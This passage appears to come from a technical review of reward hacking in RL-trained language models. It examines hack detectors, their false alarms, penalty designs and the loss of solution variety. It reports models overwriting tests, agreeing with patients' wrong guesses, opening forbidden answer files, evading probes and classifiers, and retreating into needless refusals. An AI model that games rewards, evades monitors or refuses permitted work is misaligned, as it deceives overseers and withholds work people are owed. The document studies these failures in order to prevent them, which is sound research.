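The two-hack example helps explain the result. Correct programs and wrong programs that pass earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour one over the other when both appear in a group. In about 12–14% of the groups with any passing programs, every passing program was wrong, but this share did not grow either. The wrong programs were also honest mistakes, mostly specific to one problem, so they didn't give the model a trick it could use everywhere, as overwriting `run_tests()` would.

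Zhang also found the same mistakes in the untrained models. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, wrong programs that passed the original tests contained the characteristic mistake at least as often before training as after. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the models to look for new ones.

These errors were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and compared their results on the two sets of tests. On problems where the comparison revealed a leak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. A developer could use this method to decide which tests to repair first.

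The models were small and the programs short, so larger models may still learn to exploit leaky tests. But the study shows that a consistent error doesn't necessarily spread. A hack is more dangerous when it works across many problems and gets more reward than the honest attempts it competes with.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive more general conditions under which a wrong reward does little harm. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates. In the simplest version, the score z that determines the probability of a response y changes at the rate

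dz/dt = π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the current probability of the response and A(y) is its reward minus the policy's average reward. A response therefore attracts probability only if it earns more than average, and it does so slowly if it is rare.

A wrong reward is usually harmless if it is below the policy's initial average reward, because training generally makes that response less likely anyway. For example, on Wong and colleagues' easier medical questions, agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earns slightly less reward than an average honest attempt, so missing this hack should do little damage there.

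The other case is a wrong reward for a response that the policy is very unlikely to produce. The theorem guarantees that this error is harmless only if the response's initial probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. With the simplest scaling of the model, each additional unit of time makes the threshold about 22,000 times lower. A hack that is rare at the start may therefore be harmless in a short run but take over the policy in a long one.

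A detector error can do harm by letting a bad response earn more than the best one. It can also do harm when the bad response earns less than the best one, if it still earns more than average and is more common than the best response at the start of training. The policy may then settle on the bad response for a long time. In the LeetCode task, for example, a penalty of 1.5 points would leave a flagged hack with 2 points, which is less than the 3.5 for a correct solution but more than the 1.1 that an average honest attempt earns at the start.

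Some errors can speed up learning. If a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, rewarding it accurately can make the policy settle on it, while wrongly giving it a low reward keeps the policy from getting stuck there. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large. In an experiment, they asked Qwen3-1.7B for responses that met two requirements. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only full success taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked just as well or better.

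A missed hack raises the reward of a bad response, so it is harmless at best. The categories are only a rough guide outside the simplified model. When Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models, a measure that ignored some of the harmless errors usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

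## False alarms on legitimate but unusual solutions

False alarms can train a policy to abandon good solutions. If a detector flags an unusual but valid solution more often than an ordinary one that works equally well, penalizing flagged solutions pushes the policy towards the ordinary one. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the penalty, how well each solution works, and whether the policy can keep the unusual solution while dropping whatever sets off the detector. The evidence for this comes from theory and some related experiments. No published study seems to have measured how a hack penalty affects the originality of a policy's solutions.

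### Two valid strategies

Suppose that a policy knows two valid ways to solve a problem, such as cutting the lists and searching over values in the median problem. Both succeed with the same probability s. The detector flags 2% of the responses that use the common strategy and 20% of those that use the unusual one, whether or not they pass. If a pass earns R and a flag costs λ, the average rewards are

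common strategy: Rs − 0.02λ

unusual strategy: Rs − 0.20λ

The unusual strategy earns 0.18λ less, although it works just as well. The detector's overall error rates barely show this gap. If 2% of legitimate responses use the unusual strategy, the overall false-alarm rate a is 2.4%. With a detection rate of 0.9, Youden's index J is 0.876, compared with 0.88 for a detector that flags both strategies 2% of the time.

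GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap in average advantage is 0.18λ/σ. *Rate or Fate?* analyses a form of training in which a KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Each step then multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηA), up to a common factor, where η is the step size. If σ stays the same, after n steps

ln(unusual / common) = starting value − n · η · 0.18λ / σ

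The log-odds of the unusual strategy against the common one fall by the same amount at every step, and doubling the penalty nearly doubles that amount.

If the KL penalty instead compares the policy with the starting model, the decline eventually stops. By the same formula as for random errors, the odds of the unusual strategy settle at their starting value times exp(−0.18λ / (βσ)). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under such a penalty never gives zero probability to a response that the starting model can produce, though the probability can come close to zero. In the LeetCode task, with R and λ both at 3 points and a solve rate of 35%, σ is about 1.5. An unusual strategy that starts with a 2% share would fall to 1.4% at β = 1, but to 0.05%, or about one response in 1,800, at β = 0.1. The suppression gets stronger as the policy improves because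 σ shrinks, falling to about 0.4 once every response passes and only false alarms create differences in reward.

This calculation assumes that every response using the unusual strategy has the same 20% chance of a flag, but a flag may depend on one feature that the policy can remove. In the median problem, the detector may be reacting to the two large constants, which the policy could replace with the smallest and largest entries of the lists. If the detector always flags the same fifth of the unusual solutions and never flags the rest, training can remove that fifth and leave the strategy largely intact. The policy can't avoid flags this way if the method itself looks suspicious, for instance because the code never lines up the lists.

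### When the unusual strategy survives

An unusual strategy can make up for extra flags by working better. Let s_u and s_c be the solve rates of the unusual and common strategies, and a_u and a_c their false-alarm rates. The unusual strategy earns more on average if

R(s_u − s_c) > λ(a_u − a_c)

The table shows how many percentage points more often it has to succeed.

| Difference in false-alarm rates | λ = 0.5R | λ = R | λ = 2R | λ = 5R | λ = 10R |
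|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 18 points | 9 | 18 | 36 | 90 | Impossible |
| 50 points | 25 | 50 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Jiang and colleagues needed a penalty of ten times the reward to suppress hacking on a mixture of ordinary and impossible problems. With that penalty and the false-alarm rates above, an unusual strategy that always works earns −R on average and a common strategy that never works earns −0.2R, so the policy would score higher by failing with the common strategy.

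The condition applies to each problem separately, so on a problem that the common strategy never solves, the unusual one needs to succeed only 18% of the time when λ = R. But a policy usually carries out an unfamiliar method badly at first. If the method succeeds 5% of the time now and could reach 60% with practice, the penalty will discourage it before the policy gets that practice.

Other ways of using a flag penalize the unusual strategy less. If a flag sets the reward to zero, the unusual strategy has to succeed about 1.2 times as often as the common one. When the common strategy succeeds 35% of the time, 43% is enough for the unusual one, compared with 53% under a penalty of R. Under screening, if the detector flags passes and failures at the same rate, the remaining responses have the same average reward as before, and the policy just gets fewer examples of the unusual strategy.

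### Why rare strategies have the least protection

A detector is more likely to misjudge a rare strategy than a common one. Its training data contain few examples of the rare strategy, so mistakes on them hardly affect its measured accuracy. A target for the overall false-alarm rate doesn't prevent these mistakes. If 2% of honest solutions use an unusual method, a detector could flag every one of them and still meet a 5% target.

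The policy also gets few chances to learn that a rare strategy works. The training setup of Wong and colleagues samples about 100 responses to each problem over 400 steps. A strategy with a 2% share would appear in about two of them, and a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would have a 36% chance of flagging at least one of the two. One mistake could then be half of the policy's feedback on that strategy for that problem, although training on similar problems may help.

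Repairing the detector may not bring back a strategy that has become very rare. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) shows that as a strategy becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a sample and its expected contribution to the update both approach zero. In the earlier example, the strategy's share fell to one in 1,800. If another run of the same length drew 100 samples per problem, the policy would have only about a 5% chance of trying the strategy on a given problem, even with a perfect detector.

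In the *Rate or Fate?* model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the smaller a strategy's share, the less each update changes it. False alarms therefore reduce a rare strategy's share more slowly than a common one's, but rewards also do less to reinforce it.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

The closest evidence of how false alarms that follow a pattern affect training comes from research on answer checkers. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common marker for displayed formulas. In another run, the checker rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. The table shows how many of 500 new problems the trained models solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

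| Correct answers that the checker rejects | Qwen3-1.7B, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | OLMo3-7B, 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 93.4% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Those with the marker | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Those without the marker | 85.1% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 90.0% |

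When the checker rejected answers with the marker, the models stopped writing it and then learned almost as well as with a correct checker. These rejections hurt OLMo3-7B far less than random ones, which it couldn't avoid. Requiring the marker lowered the same model's single-attempt score by about nine points, so some adjustments are harder than others.

When Qwen3-1.7B avoided the marker, its score barely fell with one attempt but fell 2.2 points with 16. This is weak evidence that the model had lost some of its variety, since 2.2 points is only 11 problems and OLMo3-7B lost just one point.

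A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at the start of training, but this only delayed learning. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive words that confused the program identifying the language. Egashira and colleagues point out that a policy cannot avoid rejection this way if the checker rejects every answer in a domain. Training on that domain can then at best plateau.

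In all these experiments, the rejected feature had little to do with how the model solved the arithmetic problem. A policy can do the same arithmetic in Chinese, but if a detector rejects searching over values, the policy has to give up that method to avoid being flagged. The results therefore show what happens when the policy can drop the feature and keep its method, and they probably understate the harm when a detector rejects the method itself.

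Real checkers make similar mistakes. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to maths problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one error. (The paper's abstract gives 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it applies only to the rejected ones.) The most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of standard maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

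Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems prone to this error. Some runs used the rule-based checker alone, and others added a small language model that re-examined each rejected answer. Adding the small model raised average accuracy by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain came on problems whose answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7% in one model and from 62.7% to 69.1% in the other. Results on three ordinary benchmarks were mixed, but the rule-based checker also graded those, so it may have hidden some of the improvement.

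This pattern fits the two-strategy calculation, since the policies lost most on the kind of answer that the checker tended to reject, but it doesn't show that they lost methods of solving problems. Wrong rejections also remove useful examples. Early in training, the rule-based checker rejected every response to 50% of the problems, but only about 35% had no correct response. On the other 15% or so, the policy learned nothing from its correct answers.

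### Giving up as a safe answer

A policy can also avoid false alarms by not attempting the task. Suppose that the detector never flags a refusal and that a refusal earns nothing. Refusing then pays better than an honest attempt if

λa > Rs

With λ = R and a false-alarm rate of 20%, this happens on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, observed a related retreat into refusal in models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but one reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusal. On clear-cut questions, a larger judge model classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking, with needless refusals a main form of it. The smallest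 model's rate rose to 48.1% on questions near the boundary between harmless and risky. A reward that also compared the answer with a reference reduced the rates on clear-cut questions to 25.5% and 11.9%.

A reward that favoured refusing caused this, rather than a detector's false alarms, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a hack penalty would have the same effect. They do show that models take the safe option when rewards are lopsided, and do so more in borderline cases, where a detector is also most likely to misjudge honest work.

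### Variety that GRPO loses without a detector

A developer who sees unusual solutions vanish during training can't simply blame the detector, because GRPO reduces variety by itself. *Rate or Fate?* describes this as competition among correct strategies. Let y_i be the share of correct responses that use strategy i. In the paper's model, this share changes at the rate

dy_i/dt = κ · y_i · (y_i − Σ y_j²)

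where κ is positive whenever J is. A strategy gains ground only if its share exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. With three strategies at 60%, 30% and 10%, that sum is 0.46, so only the most common one grows. All three earn the same reward, but training samples the common one more often and therefore reinforces it more. Eventually the strategy that was most common at the start takes over, whether or not it is the most elegant or the most useful.

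d'Aliberti and colleagues measured this loss on ModeBench, a set of tasks with several correct solutions each. Its checker reports which solution a response reached as well as whether it is correct, so no judge has to decide whether two solutions differ. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task, with no hack detector, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, Dr. GRPO, it did so on as few as 22.

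Training can also lower the success rate over many attempts. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, sampled at a lower temperature, solved 93.8% of problems within 16 attempts. After training with a correct checker, it solved 91.0%, although its single-attempt accuracy rose from 53.3% to 85.6%.

Researchers explain the loss in different ways. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. d'Aliberti and colleagues argue that concentration comes from the way training samples and reinforces responses, and that a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't favour it. In the KL version of the *Rate or Fate?* model, two strategies with equal rewards keep their relative shares indefinitely.

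When a detector's false alarms fall more often on some strategies than others, they make the rewards unequal, and a KL penalty then protects much less against narrowing. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the best policy under the penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. In the two-strategy example, the false alarms alone create a lead of 0.18λ. Late in training, GRPO's own narrowing slows as failures disappear, but false alarms continue to favour the common strategy.

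A policy that loses strategies may eventually become less accurate too. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training with five common methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and they argue that the policies had too few strategies left to solve varied problems. Their method, which prompts the model with several approaches to each problem and stops any one from dominating, avoided the drops and beat strong baselines by up to 13.4 points. But because it changes the prompts as well as the balance between strategies, the improvement doesn't prove that lost variety caused the drops.

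### Studies of hack penalties

Experiments with hack penalties have mostly counted hacks and correct solutions, and the results are often good. In *Countdown-Code*, true performance kept improving under a fixed penalty. Jiang and colleagues continued some runs with a penalty equal to the reward. In those runs, the policies trained against their detector stopped cheating and solved 21.3% of held-out problems honestly, compared with 12.5% for policies trained against the self-report probe. But a policy can get such results using only one ordinary method per problem.

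*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports little hacking in every run with two detectors whose scores shaped the reward. After training, both detectors still raised few false alarms on 275 honest responses. The researchers used the same fixed set of responses before and after training, so the test can't show whether the policy had stopped writing some kinds of honest solutions.

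Penalising reward hacks can increase variety overall, even if false alarms remove some good unusual responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a measurement of originality. It studied creative writing and clinical counselling, using a reward model to score responses and a second process to find and penalise new hacks as they appeared. The responses were more natural and less formulaic than those from training on the reward model alone. This is plausible because a policy tends to repeat phrases or structures that the reward model scores highly, and the penalties discourage such habits. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from any loss of variety caused by false alarms.

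### A test for suppression

Separating them would take at least three sets of training runs with the same starting model, problems, random seeds and penalty:

- runs with no detector, which show how much variety training removes by itself;
- runs with random false alarms, which show what the noise adds;
- runs with patterned false alarms, in which the detector flags one uncommon strategy 20% of the time and everything else 2% of the time.

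The difference between the patterned and random runs measures how much the pattern in the false alarms suppresses the unusual strategy. The tasks should have no loophole, so that missed hacks can't affect the outcome. The two false-alarm rates must also stay equal throughout training. The patterned detector will raise fewer false alarms as the policy abandons the unusual strategy, so at every step each random run should flag the same number of passing responses and the same number of failing responses as its patterned counterpart did. Egashira and colleagues tested both patterned and random errors, but not at matched rates.

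ModeBench would suit this test because its checker already identifies the strategies. In its Countdown and algebra tasks, the strategies are different ways to reach the same answer, like different algorithms for one programming problem. For ordinary code, a language model could sort the solutions by method, as in *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), which gives extra weight to uncommon correct solutions during training. The model can missort solutions when methods overlap, so people should check a sample.

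d'Aliberti and colleagues define three suitable measures. Let P be the probability that a response is correct, and q_c the share of correct responses that use strategy c. For K attempts at a problem,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − P)^K

expected number of distinct valid strategies = Σ [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K]

chance that two correct responses differ in strategy = 1 − Σ q_c²

The first two rise when the policy becomes more accurate, even if its solutions become more alike. The third depends only on how the correct responses divide among strategies.

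Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and false alarms reduce the unusual strategy's share of correct solutions from 2% to 0.05%. Over 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success stays at almost exactly 100%, because the common strategy is enough. The expected number of distinct strategies among the correct responses falls from 1.47 to 1.02, and the chance that two correct responses use different strategies falls from 3.9% to 0.1%. Success over many attempts would reveal the loss only on problems that the common strategy can't solve, so the test set needs some of these. Researchers should also report the flagged strategy's share, since an average over many strategies could hide its disappearance.

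Repeating the patterned runs with several values of the penalty λ would test the calculation, because a larger λ should lower the log-odds more. Continuing some of these runs with the false alarms switched off would show whether the lost strategy returns.

### The case for limiting exploration

Some loss of variety may be worth accepting, because hacks are often unusual solutions too. A policy that keeps to familiar methods is less likely to find a flaw in the scoring. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, policies stayed more honest when they learned from a fixed set of answers or when a strong KL penalty kept them near the starting model. Yao and colleagues warn that, when a reward is exploitable, more exploration can help a policy find better hacks rather than better solutions.

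False alarms on honest solutions that resemble hacks may even reduce hacking. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, rewarding correct solutions that also overwrote `run_tests()` probably helped hacking become dominant. Flagging those solutions would have been a false alarm under their definition, but it would probably have prevented some of the hacking.

However, false alarms are a poor way to limit exploration, because they discourage honest solutions that the detector flags and leave the hacks it misses with their full reward. They can also strengthen the incentive to hack. If an unusual method was the policy's main way to solve some hard problems, losing that method lowers its solve rate on them. With J = 0.8, if the solve rate falls from 35% to 5%, the penalty needed to make honest work more rewarding than hacking rises from 0.81R to 1.19R.

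A stronger KL penalty limits exploration more evenly. It discourages hacks the starting model rarely produces and protects unusual strategies the model already uses. However, it slows progress and, if the detector also makes random errors, lowers final accuracy.

The value of that variety depends on the task. A company that wants routine code may lose little if its model always solves typical problems the same way, and reviewers may find the code easier to check. In research, an unusual solution may be the goal. For example, a policy trained against a detector that flagged results Krenn didn't expect might have learned to stop looking for results like his ten-dimensional entanglement.

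## Setting the threshold and the penalty

A developer has to choose the threshold and the penalty together. A lower threshold allows a smaller penalty but causes more false alarms, while a higher one needs a larger penalty, which makes each false alarm more harmful.

### The cost to an unusual strategy

For a fixed penalty, the smallest λ that removes the average incentive to hack is R(1 − s)/J. False alarms cost the unusual strategy λ(a_u − a_c), where a_u and a_c are again the false-alarm rates for the unusual and common strategies. Substituting the smallest λ gives

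cost = R(1 − s) · (a_u − a_c) / J

The threshold affects only the last part, (a_u − a_c)/J. The best threshold for unusual solutions is therefore the one with the lowest extra false-alarm rate per unit of J, which is not necessarily the one with the highest J.

The table compares two invented settings of one detector on a problem that the policy solves 35% of the time. J uses the common strategy's false-alarm rate because nearly all honest responses follow that strategy.

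| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms, common strategy | 3% | 0.5% |
| False alarms, unusual strategy | 25% | 4% |
| J | 0.87 | 0.595 |
| Smallest penalty that deters hacking | 0.75R | 1.09R |
| Cost to the unusual strategy | 0.16R | 0.04R |

Under either setting, the average hack earns the same reward as the average honest attempt. To avoid becoming rarer, the unusual strategy has to succeed 16 percentage points more often than the common one under the sensitive setting, but only 4 points more often under the strict one. The strict setting is therefore better for variety, even though it misses four times as many hacks.

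### Why the strict setting depends on random misses

This result assumes that the detector misses hacks at random. If it catches some kinds less often than others, a penalty just large enough to deter the average hack leaves the harder-to-detect kinds more rewarding than honest work.

Suppose nine in ten hacks are blatant and the rest are subtle. The sensitive setting catches 94% of the blatant hacks and 54% of the subtle ones. The strict setting catches 66% and 6%. The average detection rates are still 90% and 60%, but deterring subtle hacks now takes a penalty of 1.27R under the sensitive setting and 11.8R under the strict one. The unusual strategy then loses 0.28R under the sensitive setting and 0.41R under the strict one, which reverses the earlier order of the two settings. In this example, the strict setting keeps its advantage only if it catches at least 9% of the subtle hacks.

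A larger penalty also increases the policy's incentive to switch from hacks the detector catches to hacks it misses. A hack that is never caught earns λ more than one that is always caught, so switching gains 0.75R at the sensitive setting's original penalty and 1.09R at the strict setting's. The strict setting also starts with 40% of hacks unflagged, compared with 10% for the sensitive setting, so the policy has more unflagged hacks to learn from.

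Jiang and colleagues saw a policy make this switch under a penalty of ten times the reward, triggered by a classifier that scores code by its wording. At first, a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest solution 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%. Of 344 hacks, 339 scored below 0.5, and most no longer contained comments. Hacks again made up 46% of the passing responses in training. The researchers' own detector, which played no part in that run, flagged 96% of them. The same penalty nearly eliminated hacking when that detector triggered it, so a large penalty can work well, but only with a detector that the policy cannot easily evade.

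### Precision, detection rate and J

Published advice on where to set the threshold seems to conflict. Plesner and colleagues favour precision in answer verifiers. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms to get a high detection rate. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* suggests choosing the threshold with the highest J, because J determines how fast the policy learns when errors are random.

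The first two agree if "precision" is read correctly. A verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so high precision means few missed hacks. A detector's precision is the share of flags that are correct, so high precision means few false alarms. The table applies the two invented settings to 1,000 passing responses, of which 100 are hacks and 900 are honest responses that use the common strategy.

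| Setting | Hacks flagged | Honest responses flagged | Precision as a detector | Precision as a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 27 | 77% | 98.9% |
| Strict | 60 | 4.5 | 93% | 95.7% |

A developer who applied advice about verifiers to a detector's precision would choose the strict setting, the opposite of the intended one. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that also supports missing few hacks. It shows that the accuracy achievable with an imperfect verifier depends on how many correct answers it still accepts when it accepts almost no wrong ones. For a detector, that corresponds to the false-alarm rate at a threshold low enough to catch nearly every hack.

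Maximising J can lead to the same choice. Wong and colleagues measured one probe, trained on deception data, at three thresholds. The last two columns below are calculated for a solve rate of 35%, and the final column is for a strategy that the probe wrongly flags twice as often as honest work in general.

| Intended false-alarm rate | d | a | J | Smallest deterrent penalty | Cost to the strategy |
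|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 5.3R | 0.04R |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 1.6R | 0.15R |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 1.3R | 0.53R |

The lowest threshold, in the last row, has the highest detection rate and the highest J. Lowering the threshold also raised J from 0.08 to 0.27 for the researchers' medical probe, and slightly for their biography probe. On these tasks, all three pieces of advice lead to the same choice.

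However, none of them takes unusual strategies into account. Moving from the second row to the third raises J by only 0.07 but more than triples the harm to the strategy. A developer who wants to preserve variety might stop at the second row and use a somewhat larger penalty.

J also weights a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms equally. That is reasonable when errors are random. When errors follow a pattern, missed hacks can spread, while some false alarms fade as the policy drops whatever triggers them. Detection then deserves more weight, unless the false alarms are triggered by a method the developer wants to keep.

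### Five ways to apply the same flags

The choice also depends on what a flag does to the reward. The table shows GRPO advantages for the ordinary solution, hack, unusual solution and failed attempt from the earlier median problem. Suppose the detector scores the hack at 0.9, the unusual solution at 0.6 and the other two at 0.1, and flags anything above 0.5. It then catches the hack but also wrongly flags the unusual solution.

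| Use of the flag or score | Ordinary solution | Hack | Unusual solution | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 3 points | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Fixed penalty of 6 points | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Penalty of 3 points × score | +1.53 | −0.60 | +0.20 | −1.13 |
| Zero reward | +1.71 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.34 |
| Reward cut by three quarters | +1.72 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.78 |
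| Screening | +1.00 | None | None | −1.00 |

A proportional penalty is smaller for the unusual solution here because the detector gave it a lower hack score. With a fixed penalty of 6 points, the failed attempt has a positive advantage, so training reinforces code that doesn't work.

### Fixed and proportional penalties

*Countdown-Code* tested fixed penalties with a perfect detector, which removes the effect of errors. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had first been trained on examples, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then produced a policy that hacked in 96% of its responses. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from a hack's reward of 1 brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The share of correct solutions recovered and kept rising throughout training.

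As the penalty grew, the share of passing solutions that were hacks also fell on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

Prompts that forbade hacking suppressed it faster but also lowered the share of correct solutions, which fell to zero with the stricter prompt and settled near 40% with the milder one. Removing the hacks from the initial training examples worked best, with about 78% of solutions correct.

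Even the smallest penalty, which still gave a detected hack 0.75 points, worked in this experiment. Based on average rewards, that penalty deters hacking only when the policy solves more than 75% of problems. The model's success after training on clean examples suggests that it could reach that rate, which may explain the result. A detected hack also always earned more than a failure, so the rewards never favored failing over hacking.

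With imperfect detectors, the size of the penalty mattered more. Wong and colleagues varied the threshold, the penalty and its form on their LeetCode task. Fewer runs ended in hacking when the average penalty in the first 20 steps was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking, and the policies learned to hack without first learning to evade the detector.

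This is consistent with the deterrence condition, which at a solve rate of 35% requires the expected penalty on a hack to exceed that on an honest attempt by 1.95 points. With the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points produce differences of about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5, so only the 6-point penalty meets the condition.

However, larger penalties were also weakly associated (correlation −0.24) with policies that changed their activations to lower the probe's score. With a proportional penalty of up to 6 points, 40% of runs degenerated, and the policy learned to return only incorrect code while lowering the probe's score.

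The sizes of the rewards help explain this outcome. At a solve rate of 20%, the reward for passing tests adds 0.6 points to an average honest attempt. Under this penalty, lowering the probe's score by 0.1 also adds 0.6 points, and the policy can do that on every response, including those that fail the tests. A fixed penalty rewards lowering the score only if the score drops below the threshold.

### Zero reward and scaled-down rewards

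Setting a flagged response's reward to zero makes honest work earn more than hacking under the sensitive setting, but not under the strict one. At a solve rate of 35%, a hack earns 0.10R on average under the sensitive setting, while honest work earns 0.34R. Under the strict setting, a hack earns 0.40R and honest work 0.35R. A developer who cannot penalize a flagged response by more than its full reward therefore needs a high detection rate.

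Under the sensitive setting, giving flagged responses zero reward lowers the unusual strategy's expected reward by 0.08R. Subtracting a penalty lowers it by 0.16R, because the penalty also applies to flagged responses that fail. If the trainer subtracts the penalty only from flagged responses that pass, a penalty of 0.73R is enough to deter hacking, and the unusual strategy's expected reward falls by 0.06R.

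Another option is to scale the reward down instead of subtracting from it. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compared the two on LeetCode problems where the model could overwrite the tests. Wu and Tang call their method "advantage modification", but it changes the rewards before GRPO calculates the advantages. Their detector projects the model's activations onto a direction associated with taking shortcuts, and only responses that score above their group's average lose reward. The table shows the results at the main setting, α = 2, where α controls the strength of either method.

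| Model | No intervention | Subtracted penalty | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, hacking | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, problems solved | 1.2% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang attribute the difference to how the penalty is distributed. Scaling takes the most from high-reward responses, whereas subtraction takes the same amount from failures as from successes. But the two methods also differed in strength. The scaling formula multiplies the reward by 1 − αg, where g rises from 0.5 for a response just above the group's average towards 1 for one far above it. At α = 2, the multiplier runs from 0 towards −1, so scaling cancels the reward or makes it negative. If a hack earns a reward of 3.5 and is one standard deviation above average, scaling lowers its reward by 5.1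 points, to −1.6, while subtraction lowers it by only 2.

At α = 1, where scaling can only reduce the reward, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mild scaling works better than a subtracted penalty of the same strength.

Wu and Tang also trained both models without access to the tests. The models could not overwrite them, so almost every loss of reward came from a false alarm. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems without an intervention, 15.0% with scaling and 12.7% with subtraction. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 6.8%, 6.8% and 6.4%. The researchers consider these differences too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who can close a known loophole could use the same comparison to estimate how much false alarms lower the solve rate.

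### Screening

Screening avoids pushing the policy away from wrongly flagged solutions, but it still changes which responses the policy learns from. Under the sensitive setting, the trainer drops 25% of unusual solutions and 3% of common ones. Hacks that the detector misses stay in the group and count as successes.

Even perfect screening may not prevent hacking. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent to reach a target number by arithmetic. The prompt gives a range, and the target is always the lowest number in it. A file contains the answer, but the prompt forbids opening it. With ordinary GRPO, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Dropping every such response during training suppressed hacking in only one of three runs.

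In a simplified model where the trainer drops every hack and the policy's score for each type of response changes independently, the score for hacking never changes. Training raises the score for honest successes and lowers the score for honest failures by the same amount. While failures are more common than successes, this makes honest responses less likely overall and hacks slightly more likely. But at a starting solve rate of 20%, a rare hack becomes at most 1.25 times as common before declining. The failed runs therefore probably had another cause, such as leakage, in which updates to honest responses also raise the score for hacking.

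A penalty can counteract such side effects because it discourages hacks directly. In the same task, all of Fel and colleagues' activation-based penalties suppressed hacking within about ten updates, and the policies ended up solving 96–98% of problems honestly. The researchers subtracted reward from responses that scored above the average of their group of 32 and added reward to those that scored below it. They also reduced the adjustment when the task rewards in a group varied little. This should limit the damage from false alarms late in training, when nearly every response succeeds, but it also weakens the penalty in a group made up entirely of successful hacks.

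Screening is much less risky than a penalty when a detector raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold of their medical probe until it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest responses in the validation data. When they combined this threshold with screening and easier questions, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of runs without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points.

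Results on other tasks were mixed. In the LeetCode task, screening kept policies from changing their activations to evade the probe, but some still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening did not help with a language-model judge. In the biography task, screening made the probe slightly less effective. Screening can also leave few responses in a group, often with identical rewards, which has the same effect as training on a smaller batch. Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes but not with judges.

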